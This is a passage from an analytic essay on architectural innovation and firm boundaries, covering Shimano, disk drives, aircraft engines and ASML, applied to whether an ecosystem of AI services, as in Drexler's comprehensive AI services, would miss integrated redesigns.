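The differences are large and consistent, but it is less clear whether the organization caused them. MacCormack and colleagues included only successful open-source projects, because most others had just one or two developers. Volunteers may avoid a program in which every change breaks something else, so projects with tangled code may fail to attract a community. In that case, the design would determine what kind of organization could form around it.

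When Netscape released its browser code under the name Mozilla, outside developers rejected it as too complex. A team at Netscape then redesigned the code to do the same things in a more modular way. This goes against a strict reading of Conway's law, because the team worked inside a company and still produced a modular design.

The software comparison and the review measure different things, so their findings need not conflict. MacCormack and colleagues asked whether a scattered community writes a more modular program than a close-knit team. Many of the studies in the review asked whether particular groups of contributors corresponded to particular modules. An open-source program can be modular even if its contributors work on any module they like.

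### The mirroring trap

Researchers in the other 74 studies asked whether mirroring helps. Colfer and Baldwin argue that it usually does while the technology is stable, because it puts people in contact where problems are most likely to arise and spares them from following everything else. But they also describe a "mirroring trap", in which a firm organizes itself so closely around its current product that it misses or can't respond to an architectural innovation from outside.

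The review found five examples, but one is Henderson and Clark's own study of aligners, so it adds only four to the evidence for the original theory. In two of the four, which covered the chemical, steel and pharmaceutical industries, old habits of communication and problem-solving kept companies from noticing innovations that cut across departments. In another, reliance on working relationships from an earlier architecture led to design flaws that grounded two fleets of aircraft.

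The last case is construction in the United States, where specialist firms each do part of a building and have been unable to adopt improvements that several of them would have to make together. This case is the least like Kasper's, because a specialist may understand such an improvement and still be unable to make the other firms go along with it.

Colfer and Baldwin recommend "partial mirroring," in which a firm divides up work according to the product's structure but makes sure its people know about more than their own tasks. This costs more than strict mirroring. Twenty of the studies of firms described partial mirroring, and every one of those firms did well. These results may overstate the benefits because, as Colfer and Baldwin point out, management researchers like to study successful firms. Firms that paid for wider knowledge and got nothing from it may never have entered the sample.

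In ten of the studies, firms got into trouble by dividing up the work as though the product were modular, before anyone had worked out how its parts affected each other. In the 1990s and early 2000s, several carmakers tried to hand the design and testing of whole modules to suppliers. Ford moved quickly and failed, while Hyundai went more slowly and appeared to be succeeding. Chrysler had a similar problem on a smaller scale when it gave a supplier written specifications for the Jeep Cherokee's windshield wipers. The supplier misunderstood some of them, the design failed, and the two companies had to start again. The second time, their engineers met in person and telephoned each other every day.

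Firms can also depart from mirroring deliberately, which Colfer and Baldwin call breaking the mirror. One way is to design a modular product inside a single close-knit firm. The toolmaker Black & Decker did this when several of its departments worked together on a set of standard components for a wide range of power tools. This takes determined effort, because people who sit near each other and get along tend to let the parts they design depend on each other.

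The other way is for separate companies to work closely on parts that depend heavily on each other. This requires a relational contract, an understanding that courts can't fully enforce but that holds because both sides expect to gain from continuing to work together. Toyota, Honda and Nissan, for example, taught their own methods to their suppliers and set clear rules for sharing the savings. Such arrangements don't always work. When Polaroid was developing its SX-70 instant camera, its suppliers were unresponsive, and it ended up making the film and batteries itself.

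### What happens when the design changes

Most of this research compares a product's structure with an organization's at one point in time. It supports Henderson and Clark's premise that the two tend to match, but it can't show that firms with a closer match do worse when the architecture changes. To test that, researchers would have to measure the match at several firms before a change and then see which firms did worse.

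*Why do product and organizational architectures misalign* (2017) found that the mismatch between product and organization grew when engineers took on innovative tasks. The engineers did not fully understand which elements of the design belonged together, so they focused on the wrong dependencies. This fits Henderson and Clark's account well, although the study did not show that the mismatch led firms to lose their markets.

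The ten industry studies in Colfer and Baldwin's review follow changes over time. In nine of them, firms were well matched to the existing architecture when a better one appeared, and then either reorganized or left the industry. That is roughly what the theory predicts, but an industry can come to match a new architecture because new firms replace old ones, without any old firm learning to reorganize.

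In all seven industry studies that looked only for a match between product and organization, the new architecture was more modular than the old one, and specialists took over work that large firms had done in-house. Only two of the ten industries, bicycle drive trains and British construction, moved towards integration.

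## Other industries: where integration won and where specialists held on

In the early 1980s a bicycle maker could buy a gear lever, a chain and a hub from three different companies, and the parts would work together. This market resembled an ecosystem of AI services more than any single firm does, because dozens of suppliers improved their own parts and no company controlled how they fitted together. That arrangement lasted until one supplier, Shimano, redesigned several parts to work only with each other. In *The Power of Integrality*, Fixson and Park (2007) reconstructed what happened between 1980 and 1990 from magazines, repair manuals, interviews and a yearly list of new bicycle models.

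### How Shimano ended the market for separate bicycle parts

Fixson and Park follow six bicycle components: brake levers, shifters, derailleurs, freewheels, chains and hubs. The shifter is the lever that changes gear. It pulls a cable attached to the derailleur, which pushes the chain sideways from one toothed wheel, or sprocket, to the next. The freewheel carries the rear sprockets and sits on the hub. More than 50 firms supplied these parts, and over half of those firms made three or fewer of the six.

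Before 1985 most riders found a gear by feel, moving the lever until the chain ran properly. Shimano's index shifting gave the lever preset positions, and each click moved the chain one sprocket across. That works only if the parts match closely. If each click moves the derailleur 5 millimetres but the sprockets are 5.5 millimetres apart, the chain is 2 millimetres out of line after four clicks. On older bicycles riders corrected such mismatches by hand, so suppliers could ignore them.

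Shimano redesigned the shifter, derailleur, freewheel and chain together. Fixson and Park count two of its components that contributed to changing gear in 1980, four in 1985, and five after Shimano introduced its HyperGlide freewheel in 1989. HyperGlide let riders change gear while pedalling hard, and it fitted onto the hub in only one position. The parts were still levers, chains and sprockets, so in Henderson and Clark's terms this was an architectural innovation.

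Shimano put index shifting on its most expensive road parts in 1985, on a mid-priced range in 1986 and on a cheap one in 1987. By 1990 almost every new bicycle had a drivetrain from a single supplier:

| Share of new US models | 1984 | 1985 | 1988 | 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Road bicycles with all six parts from one supplier** | 5.6% | 13.4% | 38.8% | 94.2% |
| **Mountain bicycles with all six parts from one supplier** | – | 7.0% | 46.8% | 94.3% |
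| **Road bicycles with Shimano index shifting** | 0% | 3% | 51% | 57% |
| **Mountain bicycles with Shimano index shifting** | – | 0% | 77% | 78% |

These are shares of the models a magazine listed, nearly all costing more than $150, not shares of sales, so a popular model counts the same as one that hardly sold. But the change is so large that better sales data would probably show a change in the same direction.

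Fixson and Park also measured how concentrated each market was by adding up the squares of every firm's percentage share. A market split evenly among ten firms would score 1,000, and a monopoly would score 10,000. The score for road-bicycle hubs rose from 1,000 in 1984 to 4,150 in 1990, although hubs had little to do with changing gear until HyperGlide. A hub maker could lose its customers because of a redesign that began with other parts.

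This is why even a good specialist couldn't recover just by improving its component. A firm that made only chains could once sell to any bicycle maker, but as Shimano's share grew, fewer bicycles could use that firm's chains. Even if the firm understood index shifting perfectly, it would still need a shifter, a derailleur and a freewheel to go with its chain.

Firms that made most of the drivetrain could at least respond. SunTour, which made all six parts, introduced its own index shifting in 1986. The Italian company Campagnolo followed in 1987, and Sachs/Huret at the end of that year. Yet Fixson and Park write that rivals took several years to match Shimano's performance because they struggled to identify which details of the combined design produced it. SunTour had been slightly ahead of Shimano in both road and mountain bicycles in the early 1980s. By 1988, SunTour's index system was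 on 14% of mountain models and Shimano's was on 77%.

SunTour responded quickly, so it is a poor example of a firm that missed a system-level redesign. It saw that index shifting mattered but had trouble building a system as good as Shimano's, which is a failure of implementation. Most of the specialists had a different problem because each lacked the other parts of the system.

Incompatibility alone wasn't enough for Shimano to win, even though it could lock rivals out without making the product better. In the early 1980s, Shimano sold aerodynamic component sets that didn't fit other firms' parts, but most customers saw little value in them, and Shimano went back to interchangeable ones. The comparison with index shifting isn't perfect, because Shimano had also tried to make dealers buy special tools for the aerodynamic sets, whereas it gave away the tools for index shifting and sent technicians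 to teach dealers how to use them.

Shimano's timing was also good. Mountain bicycles were becoming popular, and riders on rough ground particularly want to keep their hands on the handlebar and their eyes on the path. Fixson and Park checked two other explanations, and found no significant difference between the three big firms in magazine advertising and no large difference in the range of prices they covered.

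Shimano gained market power after the redesign. In 1984 it had only 12% to 20% of the market for each road-bicycle part, so it wasn't dominant enough to force its design on the industry, but it already made all six parts. Fixson and Park argue that a firm with such a wide range is more likely to be able to redesign the whole, so a firm's boundaries can be a cause of architectural innovation as well as a result of it. One industry isn't enough to establish that as a rule. Still, the companies that assembled bicycles also dealt with every part, and they didn't produce the redesign.

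### The modularity trap

A company can buy interchangeable parts for so long that it loses the ability to design them together. Henry Chesbrough and Ken Kusunoki called this the modularity trap. They illustrated it with the hard disk drive head, the part that reads and writes data.

When engineers understand a type of head well, a drive maker can write a specification and buy from the cheapest supplier without doing its own research on heads. A new type of head can end this arrangement. Magnetoresistive heads, which IBM brought to market in the early 1990s, detect the disk's magnetic field through small changes in electrical resistance. They can read weaker signals, so the disk can hold more data. But resistance also changes with temperature, so the heat from brushing against a bump on the disk can disturb the signal. Engineers therefore have to design the head, disk surface and electronics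 to work together.

A drive maker with researchers in all of these areas can study the problem directly. One that has always bought heads to a specification may not know what to specify, and its supplier may know little about the rest of the drive. GCA had a similar problem with its lenses, but the drive maker deliberately chose to rely on a supplier, and that saved money for years.

The trap can get worse with time. *Towards a dynamics of modularity* (2005), which also draws on disk-drive research, describes companies whose organization no longer suits their technology and whose past choices make it harder to adapt. A disk-drive maker that closed its head laboratory ten years ago might have nobody left who would notice that it needs one.

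Chesbrough and Kusunoki also describe the opposite mistake, in which a firm keeps designing everything together after the technology has moved from an integrated phase back to a modular one. The firm then spends effort on coordination it no longer needs. Fixson and Park cite an example from numerical controllers, the computers that run machine tools. The arrival of the microprocessor in about 1969 made their architecture more integrated for a few years, and then the earlier movement towards modular designs resumed. A specialist that survived those years might have found a market for its products again.

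Fixson and Park summarize Melissa Schilling's theory of why products become more or less modular. She argued that products become less modular when parts made specifically for each other perform much better, and when customers find it hard to judge or assemble the parts. They become more modular when suppliers have very different abilities and customers want very different things. Index shifting fits the first half of the theory, since matched parts did something that mixed parts couldn't, while personal computers fit the second half better.

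### Firms that know more than they make

Aircraft engine makers buy complex parts from other companies without falling into the modularity trap, at least in the case studied in *Knowledge specialization, organizational coupling, and the boundaries of the firm* (Brusoni, Prencipe and Pavitt, 2001). They bought engine control systems, which regulate how much fuel the engine burns, among other things, from outside suppliers but kept knowledge of the technology themselves.

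Brusoni, Prencipe and Pavitt give two reasons why such a firm has to know more than it needs for the parts it makes. The technologies in a product improve at different speeds, and the parts can affect each other in ways that nobody predicted. Engine controls, for example, moved from mechanical and hydraulic devices to digital electronics while turbines changed more gradually. A faster controller might let an engine run safely closer to its limits. The controller's supplier has no particular reason to study what this would allow in the compressor's design, and the compressor's designers may not know that the controller has improved, so somebody at the engine maker has to understand enough about both.

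With this wider knowledge, the firm can coordinate suppliers that otherwise work separately and get some of the benefits of both specialization and integration. Brusoni and Prencipe (2001), in *Managing Knowledge in Loosely Coupled Networks*, conclude more generally that what to make and what to know are separate decisions. Many researchers had assumed that a firm that stopped making a part would also stop learning about it.

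This is the same idea as partial mirroring, applied to suppliers instead of departments, and it limits what one can conclude from bicycles and disk drives. In those industries, a firm that made only some of the parts was badly placed when the architecture changed, but the engine makers show that a firm can outsource a part and still know how it fits. Keeping that knowledge doesn't always prevent mistakes, though. Pratt & Whitney was a system integrator with six teams responsible for the whole engine, and its component teams still overlooked loads that damaged parts of the PW4098.

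Chip makers offer a different kind of evidence because they regularly replace their own manufacturing processes. Iansiti (2000), in *How the Incumbent Can Win*, compared projects to introduce a major new generation of process technology at all the major competitors in the semiconductor industry. Some projects took a revolutionary approach and others an evolutionary one. Companies differed a lot in their results and could switch approaches over time, which is hard to reconcile with a strong version of the view that old habits trap established firms.

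Better projects tended to have experienced people and a greater ability to run experiments. Revolutionary improvement was associated with research experience and the capacity to run many experiments in parallel, while evolutionary improvement was associated with experience of earlier projects and getting each result quickly.

If a batch of test wafers takes six weeks to get through a factory, a company that runs one batch at a time gets eight or nine results a year. With ten batches at once, it gets more than eighty and can try combinations of changes that would each look bad alone. Running batches in parallel helps less if every experiment has to build on the result of the one before. In that case, the company would do better to shorten the six weeks.

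Iansiti's results are associations, so they don't prove that more experiments cause better projects. A company with more money may be able to afford both. The chip makers also knew that a new generation was coming, and roughly when, whereas Kasper had no warning that its gap-setting mechanism had become the most important part of the machine. The study is therefore better evidence that incumbents can manage a large change they expect than that they will notice an unexpected one.

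### ASML against Nikon and Canon

Lithography, the industry in which Henderson and Clark found their best examples, later produced what seems to be a counterexample. After 1986 Nikon and Canon dominated the industry, and both made most of their machines' important parts themselves. ASML, which overtook them, bought nearly all of its important parts from other companies.

ASML began in 1984 as a joint venture between Philips, the Dutch electronics company that had built its first stepper in 1973, and ASM International, a chip equipment maker. It lost money for years, and ASM International pulled out. Chuma (2005), in *Increasing Complexity and Limits of Organization in the Microlithography Industry*, reports that ASML had less than 10% of the world market in 1990, behind even Hitachi, while Nikon and Canon together held 70% to 75% until about 1995. ASML's share reached 14% in 1995, about 30%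 in 2000 and more than half in 2002, although Chuma describes the race after that as very close.

Part of the increase came from ASML buying Silicon Valley Group's lithography business, the former Perkin-Elmer operation that had struggled with step-and-scan. By then scanning steppers, usually called scanners, had become the standard design for advanced chips.

Chuma's fieldwork shows how differently the three companies obtained their parts in the early 2000s:

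| | ASML | Nikon | Canon |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lens design and assembly** | Zeiss | In-house | In-house |
| **Moving stage** | Philips | In-house | In-house |
| **Machine body** | Philips group | In-house and group companies | In-house and group companies |
| **Alignment system** | Mainly Zeiss and Philips | In-house | In-house |
| **Laser** | Mainly Cymer | Mainly Cymer | Mainly Cymer |
| **Design of the software system** | In-house | In-house | In-house |

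ASML's final assembly reportedly added less than 10% of a machine's value. Its machines were also easier to take apart. Customers could remove the stages for maintenance, rely on automatic calibration when they put them back, and replace the lens in their own factory.

Chuma rejects the conclusion that modular design beat integrated design. A fully modular machine would meet its specification whenever each part met its own, and ASML's machines were far from that. In 2000 each needed 4 to 10 days of final assembly, 20 to 30 days of adjustment for the particular customer and another 20 to 30 days of testing after installation. Nikon's took longer, at 40 to 60 days for adjustment and 30 to 50 for testing, but engineers had to tune each company's machines as whole systems. ASML's scanners had more than ten million lines of control software, and researchers guessed that 20% to 30% of it cut across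 several modules.

ASML had unusually close ties to its suppliers. It paid for access to research at Philips, which was a short drive away, and could use Philips's lithography patents for free. Its exclusive alliance with Zeiss covered research, design, planning and pricing, and it gave Zeiss an interest-free loan to be repaid in lenses. Chuma remarks that if one counts ASML, Philips and Zeiss as a group, most of the formal difference from Nikon and Canon disappears.

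GCA and ASML both bought lenses from Zeiss, but GCA left the industry and ASML won. Chuma thinks that depending on outside lens makers was one reason GCA and Hitachi left. Buying lenses can't fully explain either outcome, and ASML probably had a much closer relationship with Zeiss than GCA did.

### Why the lead changed in the 1990s

Chuma's explanation is that the problem came to involve more than the machine. In the mid-1990s chip makers began using deep ultraviolet light along with techniques for printing features smaller than the light's wavelength. Adner and Kapoor (2008), in *Value Creation in Innovation Ecosystems*, report that the first deep ultraviolet generation required a new laser, lens material, mask material and resist. When a pattern came out wrong, the fault could lie in any of them, or in how two of them interacted.

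The formula for the smallest feature, k × wavelength ÷ NA, gives a rough idea of how much this mattered. ASML's first scanner using light of 0.193 microns came out in 1998. It had an NA of 0.60 and a smallest feature of 0.150 microns, which implies a k of about 0.47. Its best machine of 2004 used the same wavelength but had an NA of 0.93 and a smallest feature of 0.065 microns, so k had fallen to about 0.31. Features became 2.3 times smaller, with a factor of 1.55 from the higher NA and 1.49 from the lower k, so nearly half of the improvement came from k. A lens maker can raise NA, but lowering k depends heavily on masks, resists and how a chip maker runs its factory.

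ASML worked with those other companies more than its rivals did. It installed most of its prototypes at IMEC, a research institute in Belgium, where outside firms could test their products on them. One IMEC project that began in 1999 brought together 7 researchers from ASML, 17 from five makers of resist, 13 from five chip makers and several from other equipment firms. Resist makers could try their chemicals on a machine that wasn't yet on sale, and ASML learned how its machine behaved with real resists.

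Chuma calls ASML's advantage "interim modularity", meaning that dividing a machine into modules can help people communicate while they are still developing it, even if the modules turn out not to be independent. ASML described the software for its new machine of 2000 in standard diagrams that showed which modules depended on which, and linked the diagrams to a simulator. Engineers at Philips or a university could then see where their work affected someone else's. Nikon's integrated design may have worked very well inside Nikon, but outsiders would have found it harder to contribute.

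The idea is persuasive, but the evidence is mostly indirect. Chuma counted papers at the industry's main technical conference and found that ASML began co-writing many of them with chip makers and materials suppliers in the mid-1990s, while Nikon and Canon mostly wrote alone. The joint papers show that companies worked together, but they don't show that modular diagrams made this possible. Chuma also notes that Japanese chip makers had until recently kept their processes secret from equipment makers, so Nikon and Canon may have had fewer partners to choose from.

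Nikon and Canon also suffered because their customers, Japan's chip makers, lost ground in the 1990s, while ASML sold well to the growing contract manufacturers in Taiwan, including TSMC, in which Philips was a partner. Chuma tested this explanation with yearly market shares from 1986 to 2003. Nikon's share rose and fell with Japan's share of world chip sales, but in the deep ultraviolet years it was lower than that relationship could explain. For Canon, the extra shortfall in those years was too weak to distinguish from chance. The decline of Japan's chip makers therefore doesn't fully explain Nikon's losses, but with only 18 years of data, the test can't separate the effect of deep ultraviolet light from that of anything else that changed in the late 1990s.

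Nikon does not appear to have fallen behind in components. Chuma judged that it still had the better technology in individual elements, and in 2004 ASML and Zeiss agreed to pay Nikon $147 million to settle a patent dispute. ASML's products were not far ahead either. It sold a machine that could print 0.10-micron features in 2001, a year before Nikon and Canon, but all three introduced 0.08-micron machines in 2003.

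### What making the lens was worth

In Adner and Kapoor's full model, the benefit of making lenses in-house grows as a generation of lithography machines gets older, so ASML's success doesn't mean that making parts in-house was generally a mistake in the industry. The model implies no clear advantage in the first few years, but by the fifteenth year a firm with its own lenses would have roughly one and a half times the market share of a similar firm without them.

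Their explanation is more about bargaining than understanding. Early in a generation, the main risk is that the supplier can't solve the technical problem, and owning the supplier doesn't make that problem easier. Later the problem is mostly solved, but the supplier may demand better terms because its customer can't easily go elsewhere. ASML's exclusive contracts and loans could have protected it from much of this later risk without a merger. If so, ASML is an exception to the statistical pattern but still fits the reasoning behind it.

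The same model gives some support to Henderson and Clark. Firms that had sold an earlier generation had about half the market share of comparable newcomers. Adner and Kapoor included prior experience only as a control, and the result can't separate poor understanding from weak incentives, but their data cover nearly twenty more years than Henderson and Clark's study.

ASML later became the only company to sell machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, which has a wavelength of 0.0135 microns. It also brought some of the work in-house by buying Cymer, the laser supplier, in 2013. Cymer's light source was one of the hardest parts of the new machines to develop. ASML still gets its optics from Zeiss.

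### Who understood the whole system

Across these industries, whether a firm made its own parts is a poor guide to whether it won. Whether anyone understood how the parts worked together is a better one:

| | Who made the parts | Who had the system knowledge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Shimano** | Shimano | Shimano | Took most of the market |
| **SunTour** | SunTour | SunTour, but it took years to match the new design | Lost its early lead |
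| **Single-part bicycle suppliers** | Each made one or a few | No single supplier | Almost all disappeared |
| **Aircraft engine controls** | Outside suppliers | The engine makers | Engine makers could integrate bought-in controls |
| **ASML** | Mainly Philips and Zeiss | ASML, with its partners | Overtook Nikon and Canon |
| **Nikon and Canon** | Mostly themselves | Each for its own machine | Lost the lead |

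System knowledge was clearly not enough by itself, since SunTour, Nikon and Canon all had a good deal of it. Their knowledge had also become incomplete, which can happen even to an excellent system integrator when the system's boundaries move. Nikon understood its machine very well, but by the late 1990s the system that determined how small a chip maker could print included resists and masks that other companies made.

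The table also relies on indirect evidence of what firms knew. Fixson and Park inferred it from the range of parts a firm made, and Chuma inferred it largely from who a firm worked with. None of these studies measured what all the competitors knew before the new design appeared.

The winners also all sold the whole product or a large part of it. Shimano could recover the cost of redesigning a chain through its sales of shifters. A firm that sold only chains would have had to persuade a shifter maker and a derailleur maker to spend money on a joint design, and then agree with them on how to divide the profits. According to Fixson and Park, some single-part suppliers tried to form alliances and joint ventures after index shifting appeared. By 1990 only a few single-part suppliers were left, in small niches.

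## Would an ecosystem of AI services miss integrated redesigns? The argument

A developer that sells a single AI service is like a company that made only bicycle chains. Its product is useful only alongside other companies' products, which it can't redesign. How much this matters depends on whether AI develops as a collection of separate services. Drexler argued at book length that it could.

### Comprehensive AI services

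Drexler thinks developers could keep building AI systems that each do a bounded task until the collection covers everything people want done. He calls this comprehensive AI services. He was responding to a common picture of advanced AI, in which researchers build a single agent that pursues open-ended goals and improves itself until it is far more capable than people. He thinks AI could become just as capable without such an agent.

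Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, adds in his summary of Drexler's report that a service has limits on its time and resources. It can still have very broad knowledge. A superhuman translator might need to know a lot of history, chemistry and psychology, but its job would end when it had translated the text.

The collection of services can become general because developing a new service is also a task. Drexler reasons that if AI gradually automates all human tasks, it will also automate the parts of AI research that people still do. When a customer needs something new, development services would work out what the customer wants, suggest designs, build and test a system, and monitor it after release. The system itself wouldn't need to be able to redesign itself.

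He thinks this would be safer than a single agent because people could intervene in more places. Developers could test each component separately and limit its information, memory and computing power. They could also make independently built systems compete on the same problem or check each other's proposals for faults. But he accepts that there is no sharp line between safe services and unsafe agents, and that advanced services would make dangerous agents easier to build. He expects somebody to build such agents unless others act to prevent it.

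Many of these safeguards depend on the boundaries between services. If removing the boundaries makes a system work better, competition will push developers to remove some of the safeguards too.

### How Drexler would combine services

Drexler's ecosystem includes system integrators. He writes that specialized services can combine to provide complex ones, and that some services would coordinate others. He also describes components as potentially "distinct, yet deeply integrated", and in a later exchange with Shah he suggested that developers could train services together if they often perform the same task together.

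He acknowledged that end-to-end training, in which developers train a whole system on its final result, had produced startling advances. But he doubted it would work for a system with very broad abilities. A system that drives cars and holds witty conversations has many different results to train on, and it isn't obvious why training one undifferentiated system on all of them would help.

Training a system on a single job can also leave gaps in what it learns. Children rarely chase balls into the road, so a system trained only on driving may not learn to expect it. But children often chase balls in playgrounds, so a component that learned about human behavior in many settings could make the car safer. Other services could use the same component.

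### The argument by analogy

Henderson and Clark's theory suggests how such an ecosystem might fail:

1. Separate developers build services behind stable interfaces.
2. What those developers know, measure and try out follows the interfaces.
3. Some better systems would require several services to change together.
4. Nobody inside the ecosystem can see and build such a system.
5. Somebody outside can.

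If all of this is true, integrated systems could displace the separate services, at least for some jobs.

Drexler's early critics made only part of this argument. Shah, Robin Hanson and Richard Ngo debated whether integrated systems would work better, but they didn't base their reviews on Henderson and Clark. The claim that developers would overlook those systems is inferred from research on manufacturing firms, so it needs support beyond the analogy.

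Suppose one company sells a service that turns scanned contracts into text, and another sells a service that answers questions about contracts. Some contracts have clauses that somebody crossed out by hand. The scanning service transcribes the words perfectly but omits the line through them, because the interface allows only plain text. The answering service then tells customers that the clauses still apply. Together, the services answer 80 of 100 test questions correctly.

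The scanning company tries adding symbols to mark crossed-out words. The existing answering service misreads the symbols, and the score falls to 76. The answering company separately trains its model to expect such symbols, but the existing scanner never supplies them, and the score falls to 79. Like the two teams in the earlier worked example, each company will reject its own change, even though the two changes together would bring the score to 92.

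### How separate the services are

Drexler's report appeared in January 2019, a month before OpenAI's first paper on the language model GPT-2, and critics later objected that the report left out foundation models. Developers train these large models on very broad data and can then adapt them to many tasks. Readers of the report could easily imagine developers training a new system from scratch for each task, which would often be very wasteful.

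Suppose training a separate system costs 100 per task, while a foundation model costs 1,000 to train and 1 to adapt to each task. For five tasks, separate systems are cheaper, at 500 versus 1,005. For fifty tasks, the foundation model is cheaper, at 1,050 versus 5,000. The up-front cost also limits how many companies can afford to train the best models, so an ecosystem with thousands of services may depend on a few suppliers.

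By 2023 Drexler accepted that language models had significantly weakened his argument that a single general system would be more complicated to build than a collection of services. He didn't consider the argument defeated. Developers were still adapting general models to particular jobs, and he expected the best systems to use several models.

Foundation models weaken the first step of the argument. A translation service and a summarizing service may be the same model with different instructions, so combining them needn't require a new architecture. The model's supplier is also better placed than the seller of a single service to see which abilities many developers need, and it can change the model they all use.

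Developers can also send training signals across an interface. A commenter on Shah's summary described a language model that supplies several other services, such as a translator and a keyboard's auto-correct. Each service could send information about its errors back to the language model. In the contract example, developers would use the answering model's mistakes to train the scanning model, which could learn to preserve the crossed-out lines even if nobody had thought to ask for them.

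Shah broadly agreed that services could work this way, but expected the information passing between them to become harder for people to interpret. If the services belonged to separate companies, the scanning company would also have to let another firm's errors change its model, which might make the scanner worse for other customers. Stable interfaces therefore describe the boundaries between companies better than those within one.

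### What developers know and measure

AI researchers seem to specialize in ways that leave some combinations of methods underexplored. Drexler notes that research combining neural networks with conventional symbolic programs requires knowledge of both fields, while specialists in just one are easier to find. He thinks history, institutions and the effort of learning a second field probably lead to too little of this combined research. His judgment is informal, and he also saw robust growth in the field, so it shows that researchers tend to specialize more than that they can't see beyond their specialties.

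Experience from use could strengthen that tendency. Drexler points out that if a thousand copies of an AI system pool their experience, the developer can collect a given amount of it in about a thousandth of the time. A scanning company could learn from millions of pages and become very good at recognizing letters. But if it never finds out which answers customers eventually receive, it won't learn that crossed-out clauses matter, even from a billion pages.

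Still, a chain of AI services is easier to test than a new arrangement of machine parts. A customer who knows the right answers can run a hundred contracts through both services in an afternoon and see that something is wrong. Kasper's customers also saw that something was wrong, but their evidence came from a factory where many other processes could have caused the fault. With software, an engineer can save the output of every stage and replay it.

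Open-source projects suggest that being able to run and modify a whole program can break the link between who works together and which parts depend on each other. But outsiders can only run a commercial AI service, and usually can't inspect or change the model. The customer in the example could trace the error to the missing lines, but would still need both companies to fix it.

### Tasks that don't divide cleanly

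In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Ngo (2019) uses writing his own review as an example. He had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which he had formed from conversations and essays and kept revising as he wrote. He doesn't see how developers could divide the work of understanding an idea among several services, or how a service that understood it would pass that understanding to one that wrote essays.

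Ngo objects to requiring that people specify, or even understand, what each module does and how it connects to the others, though he doesn't object to modules in general. He expects systems designed under that requirement to be very uncompetitive, because people aren't smart enough to know how the best internal structures work. Many services might also need the same basic abilities, in which case it would be more efficient to unify them.

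Shah reaches a similar conclusion from the history of deep learning. In computer vision and language processing, end-to-end systems had replaced more structured ones, and he saw the same thing beginning in robotics. He thinks structured systems come first because they need less computing power. He expects integrated ones to gradually replace them on any particular task once developers have enough computing power, data and model capacity. He limits this claim to performance on the task, and agrees with Drexler that structured systems would cope better with unfamiliar situations.

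Drexler replied that integrated agents seem simpler and more flexible only because people ignore the machinery inside them. Whatever lets a single system combine skills should also be available to a group of services. He expects most skills to have few direct connections anyway. A chemical company needs chemists, engineers and financial managers, but it gains little by merging their daily work, and whoever coordinates them needs only part of what each one knows.

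Drexler's best technical example partly supports Ngo. He describes a translation model containing thousands of small networks, called experts, and a managing component that sends each fragment of a sentence to a few of them. During training the experts came to specialize in different features of language, which suggests that dividing the work is efficient even inside one system. But these specialties emerged from training the system as a whole and were not assigned in advance, which is the kind of modularity that Ngo expects to win.

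Robin Hanson, in *How Lumpy AI Services?*, describes the disagreement as one about "lumps", groups of tasks that would be much less efficient if separate services did them. Economists have studied the similar question of when firms should make something themselves rather than buy it. Firms tend to do better making things that need close coordination with their main decisions, or that are hard to specify in a contract. Otherwise, Hanson writes, smaller tends to be more efficient.

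By that test, the crossed-out clauses don't require a merger, because the companies can write a specification for the missing symbols once they know about the problem. Ngo's example is harder because he can't list everything in his impression of Drexler's ideas, so he couldn't specify it for another service.

Hanson thinks the critics infer too much from the recent success of systems with little visible structure. Even the best machine-learning systems had a lot of internal structure, and he expects systems with a much wider scope to need more. He compares the critics to beginners who underestimate how hard it is to write large, unstructured programs, and to people who expected capitalism to end with a few enormous firms. He notes that particular kinds of systems have often become either more integrated or less integrated, but that these changes don't show a general trend.

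The argument assumes only that *some* better systems require coordinated changes, which is possible even if connections are as sparse as Drexler describes. The contract services are missing just one connection, and as a result they get 12 fewer answers right in every 100. The important disagreement is about how common such cases are and how much they matter. Direct comparisons of divided and unified AI systems can provide better evidence on that than analogies with chemical companies or early deep learning.

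An integrated system that gives better answers won't necessarily win the market, either. Suppose it gets 90% of questions right at 10 cents each, while a chain of services gets 85% right at 2 cents. If a mistake costs the customer $1, the average total cost per question is 20 cents for the integrated system and 17 cents for the services. If a mistake costs $10, the totals are $1.10 and $1.52. Switching to the integrated system therefore saves money only for customers whose mistakes are expensive enough.

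### Whether everyone inside would miss it

This step makes the largest claim, because one exception is enough to refute it. GCA's engineers worked in component groups, and few people at the company were responsible for the connections between components. In an ecosystem, somebody can manage such connections as a paid service. For example, a company that assembles the contract services for law firms would lose customers when the answers were wrong, so it would have a good reason to look for the cause.

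Trying every combination of services would be practical only for small groups. Suppose there are 1,000 services and an automated tester can try one combination a second. It could test every pair in about six days, but every group of three would take more than five years. With a thousand testers, groups of three would take two days and groups of four about 16 months. An integrator therefore needs some idea of which services affect each other.

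Even a complete search of existing products wouldn't find the better contract system, because the companies have withdrawn both versions it needs. The integrator would have to persuade them to bring those versions back, or build its own. Persuading them might be difficult even if everyone understood the problem. Suppose bringing back its version would cost the scanning company $1 million, while all the extra revenue would go to the answering company. The scanning company would refuse unless somebody paid it, and anyone who didn't know about the costs would think it had failed to see the better design.

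Another problem Ngo raises is that the coordinator could become much like the powerful agent that Drexler hoped to avoid. It would need a broad understanding of the world to combine services well on unfamiliar tasks, and it might have to work over very long periods to carry out complex plans. Ngo guesses that Drexler would divide the coordinator into bounded services too, which brings back the question of whether a divided system could compete.

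Drexler uses "comprehensive" to mean about the same as "general" in "artificial general intelligence", and he counts building any new system among the services. A fully comprehensive ecosystem can therefore, by definition, build an integrated system. The argument can apply only to an actual ecosystem whose services are still incomplete, or whose developers don't use them to look for better arrangements.

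Researchers could also make the opposite mistake and overlook a good arrangement of services. Ngo suggests that because people think in terms of individuals with goals, AI researchers will be biased against equally good approaches that don't involve a single agent. He offers this as a reason to expect agents. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI* calls a "deep rejection of anthropomorphism" a cornerstone of Drexler's perspective. If Drexler is right that people too readily picture AI as a mind, an ecosystem of services could lose investment to integrated systems that aren't any better.

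### What an outsider would need

The argument has to explain what outsiders have that insiders lack, because outsiders might miss the better system too. In photolithography, the newcomers had no old product to shape their judgment, and they also had experience with optics. A newcomer to AI with no old habits but little data and little money would probably not get far.

Computing power is one possible advantage. If Shah is right that integrated systems win once developers have enough of it, the company with the most computing power may be the first to build one, even if everybody saw the possibility years earlier. The small developers would then have lost because they lacked resources, and Henderson and Clark's theory would explain little of the outcome. The winner might not be an outsider either, since the companies that can afford the largest training runs may already supply the foundation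 models.

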